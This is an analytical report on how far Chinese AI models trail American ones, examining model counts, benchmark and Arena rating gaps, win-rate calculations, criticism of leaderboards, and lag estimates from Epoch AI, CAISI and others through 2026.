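The American lead is much larger among *frontier models*, which Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines as those in the top ten for training compute when they came out. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. The United States accounted for two-thirds of these models in Malik's analysis, the United Kingdom for 7 per cent and China for only 4 per cent. The percentages cover all years together, so they do not show how China has done recently. Frontier models are also selected by training compute, so a country whose companies train good models with less compute will do badly on this measure.

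Epoch also lists *large-scale models*, which took more than $10^{23}$ calculations to train. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), training at this scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Applying this threshold requires less judgement than deciding which models are notable. Epoch's team also searched non-English media and leaderboards, focusing particularly on Chinese sources. The investment firm BOND reprinted the chart, with data through 2024, in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) under a heading about the United States and China outpacing the rest of the world.

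As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models pass a fixed threshold, so the list of large-scale models becomes a weaker guide to the frontier each year. Epoch also has to estimate the training compute of many models. In the 2026 edition, HAI says that American models still use the most compute, but that it cannot fully substantiate the recent comparison with China because American developers have not reported their figures. Secrecy can also keep a model off the list, which could lower either country's total.

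## Comparing the scores of the best models

Counts of papers and models don't show how good a country's best model is. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI began to measure this directly with the performance gap, the best American model's score minus the best Chinese model's. The gap had shrunk sharply by the end of 2024, and in 2026 HAI called it "effectively closed". Most independent estimates still put Chinese models about four to eight months behind. Both findings can be right, because several months of progress make only a small difference to HAI's score.

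### Gaps on four benchmarks

HAI compared the two countries' best models on four benchmarks. Each score is the percentage of questions or tasks a model gets right, so the gaps are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | What it tests | US lead, end of 2023 | US lead, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MMLU | General knowledge in 57 academic subjects | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | Expert-level questions that combine text and images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
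| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Writing short computer programs | 31.6 | 3.7 |

A gap of 0.3 points can mean that two models are equally good, or that the benchmark is *saturated*, which is the researchers' term for when top scores are so high that the test no longer separates good models. In the same edition, Stanford HAI named MMLU and HumanEval as saturated. The best score on MMLU was 92.3 per cent, and critics say some of its questions contain errors, so even a perfect model might not reach 100.

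On MMMU, which was harder, the best model scored 78.2 per cent and the American lead was still 8.1 points. That lead had shrunk by 40 per cent in a year, while the leads on the other three benchmarks had shrunk by 88 per cent or more. One would expect this difference if saturation had exaggerated China's progress. But MMMU also requires a model to understand images, and Chinese models may have been weaker at that in particular.

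Models with similar scores on MMLU, which is saturated, can differ much more on a harder version called MMLU-Pro. Two OpenAI models that were one point apart on MMLU were nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, according to Stanford HAI. In the 2025 edition, a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, had the highest MMLU-Pro score, at 84.0 per cent. However, that ranking did not include OpenAI's o1, which had come out in December 2024 and scored 89.3 per cent in the ranking HAI printed a year later. By early 2026, the best American model scored 91.2 per cent and the best Chinese model 87.8 per cent.

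The smallest gaps are within the margin of error of the data. Stanford HAI collects scores from leaderboards and company announcements, and assumes that companies report them accurately. But it notes that developers' MMLU scores can differ by up to five points from those academic researchers measure. The benchmarks are good evidence that American leads of 13 to 32 points shrank, but they can't show whether a lead of a few points remained.

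### The Arena score

HAI's other measure, the Arena score, has no maximum. It is based on votes by users, who ask a question and choose between answers from two anonymous models. The American lead on this measure also shrank, from 9.26 per cent in January 2024 to 1.70 per cent in February 2025, so saturated tests cannot explain all of China's progress. But Arena may have a milder version of the same problem. If both models answer most users' questions well, the votes will do little to show which is better at difficult work. In 2026 HAI used only Arena to compare the two countries.

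The formula for turning a difference in ratings into an expected win rate comes from chess. If one model is $d$ points ahead of another, then

$$\text{expected win rate} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-39/400}} \approx 0.56$$

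Users would therefore prefer the American model about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean that the two were equal.

Stanford HAI instead describes the gap as 2.7 per cent, which is 39 divided by 1,464. That percentage depends on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the two models would have 503 and 464 points. The 39-point gap and the 56 per cent win rate would not change, but the percentage gap would rise to 8.4 per cent.

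Win rates make the published figures easier to compare:

| Date | Edition | US lead in points | HAI's percentage | Expected US win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2024 | 2025 | about 102–111 | 9.26% | about 65% |
| February 2025 | 2025 | 23 | 1.70% | 53% |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| March 2026 | 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

HAI gave the January 2024 gap only as a percentage. The range in points assumes that the best Chinese model scored between 1,100 and 1,200, which fits the scale of HAI's chart.

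### Why the editions disagree about February 2025

The 2025 and 2026 editions give different gaps for the same month. One reason is probably a setting called *style control*, which adjusts the ratings for features such as length and formatting that can sway voters regardless of an answer's content. Stanford HAI says in a footnote to the 2026 edition that it used Arena data with style control on. It doesn't say whether the setting was on for the 2025 chart.

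Style control can make a large difference to the scores. In 2025 Stanford HAI published results with and without it for Arena-Hard-Auto, a related benchmark judged by an AI model. OpenAI's o1-mini came first with 92.0 points without style control, but fell to 79.3 with it, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took first place.

Something similar seems to have happened to Google in the Arena data. In the 2025 edition, Google had the best American model, with 1,385 points. OpenAI's best model had 1,366, four more than DeepSeek's. In the 2026 edition, the best American model of February 2025 was OpenAI's o1, five points ahead of DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek barely changed, so the gap between the countries changed mainly because Google's model was no longer first. Style control may not be the only cause, since the footnote also describes the data as "Public", which could mean that HAI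 used a different selection of models.

According to the 2026 edition, the American lead grew from five points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. The March lead was also larger than the 23 points reported in the 2025 edition, though that comparison mixes two settings. Stanford HAI announced that the gap had "effectively closed" when it was wider than a year earlier. The announcement makes more sense as a comparison with 2023. February 2025 was also an unusually good moment for China, just after the release of DeepSeek-R1, and HAI does say that the gap fluctuated over the following year.

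The 2026 edition is less clear about whether China ever led. HAI says in the chapter highlights that models from the two countries have "traded places at the top" several times since early 2025. It says in one passage that DeepSeek "matched and surpassed" the best American systems by February 2025, and in another that DeepSeek-R1 trailed by five points. The confidence intervals of many top models overlap, so a five-point gap is probably best treated as a tie.

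A lead of 39 points is more substantial, because the 15 highest-rated models in early 2026 were only about 46 points apart. ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was the only Chinese model among them. Even without it, the gap would have been at most 49 points, since Z.ai's GLM-5 had 1,454 points.

### Criticism of Arena

Stanford HAI cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who question how well Arena measures general ability. According to HAI, they argue that companies can test or swap versions of a model without this appearing in the public record. A company that tests several versions and publishes only the best one will tend to get a higher rating, partly because chance usually inflates the best of several noisy results.

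Singh and colleagues also found that some companies get more data from Arena than others, and that training on this data improves results on tests derived from Arena. A high rating may therefore partly reflect adaptation to Arena. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using specially tuned variants of Llama 4 to climb leaderboards, which Meta disputed.

These problems could distort the US-China gap in either direction, depending on which companies benefit most. They matter more for a gap of 39 points than for the much larger gap in 2023. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, reports that in May 2023 the top American model had more than 1,300 points and the top Chinese model fewer than 1,000. That implies a win rate of at least 85 per cent for the American model, and leaderboard tactics are unlikely to account for most of the fall to 56 per cent.

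### How news reports mixed the measures

HAI published gaps in percentage points in 2025 and a gap as a percentage of Arena scores in 2026. Some journalists compared the two directly. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" from a range of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, which it dated to May 2023. The 2.7% comes from dividing Arena ratings and the earlier figures come from subtracting test scores, so the difference between them does not measure how much the gap narrowed.

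The earlier figures also describe the end of 2023, while HAI's Arena chart begins in May. The range leaves out MMMU, where the American lead was only 13.5 points. The Next Web described the 2.7 per cent gap as "shrinking", although in HAI's data it had grown over the previous year.

Rogelberg used only Arena scores, for both 2023 and 2026. A year earlier, Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025) reported that Chinese models had nearly caught up with US models on two benchmarks after trailing by double digits. That was accurate, but it left out the eight-point gap that remained on MMMU.

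### How many months behind

Researchers also measure the gap as a lag, meaning the time since the best American models reached the current level of the best Chinese models. In HAI's Arena data, the top American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, a gap of 39 points is a lag of roughly five months.

Epoch AI estimates the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6, below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3 from April of that year. Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American, which conflicts with HAI's statement that the two countries traded places.

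The US government has made its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Its method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability that the model solves the task is

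$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates the abilities that best fit the models' results and converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that the Chinese model solves half the time, the American model should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI calls these scores "Elo", like chess ratings, but they are not comparable with Arena's scores, which measure how often voters prefer one model to another.

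The gap between the models depended heavily on the choice of tests. On three sets of problems from or modelled on mathematics competitions, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro were at most three points apart. On hacking challenges, abstract puzzles and translating software between programming languages, GPT-5.5 led by 33 to 39 points. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro appeared level with American models only two months older. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some of them private, so developers could not have trained on those. But it gave equal weight to five subject areas, including hacking and abstract reasoning, which were among DeepSeek's weak points.

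CAISI is also part of a government that wants American AI to win. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, NIST quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to Epoch's average of seven, so it is hard to dismiss as political.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. Some of the improvement since April may come from a change of tests, because CAISI's main tests no longer included abstract reasoning.

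Several other estimates compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. They are relevant because the best open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese. But these estimates leave out closed Chinese models, such as ByteDance's, so they may overstate China's lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The Decoder reported that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

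The lag again depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. The analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. This is consistent with the low point in HAI's Arena data a month later.

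### Comparisons since July 2026

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). In Arena's general text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Counterpoint Research (2026) reported that K3 came just behind the two leading American models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

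Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so in about 20 cases. These results are preliminary and cover a single field, so they do not measure an overall lag.

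Analysts disagreed about what Kimi K3's release meant. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag no longer held, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, pointed out that the model's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If that score holds up, Kimi K3 was about as capable as the trend predicted. Its Arena results are still evidence of strength, particularly in front-end coding.

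The estimates still differed by subject in the autumn. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October finding that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best of them. In September, they were about seven months behind on a visual test about assembling IKEA furniture.

The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, by contrast, found a rapidly closing gap. It put the American lead at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the lead was about 3 per cent by October. The same article cited HAI's figure of 2.7 per cent for March. Bloomberg Intelligence's own figures suggest that China advanced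 steadily during 2026, but combining them with HAI's would suggest that the gap more than tripled between March and May before shrinking again. Bloomberg Intelligence also put the gap well above HAI's figure when HAI described it as effectively closed.
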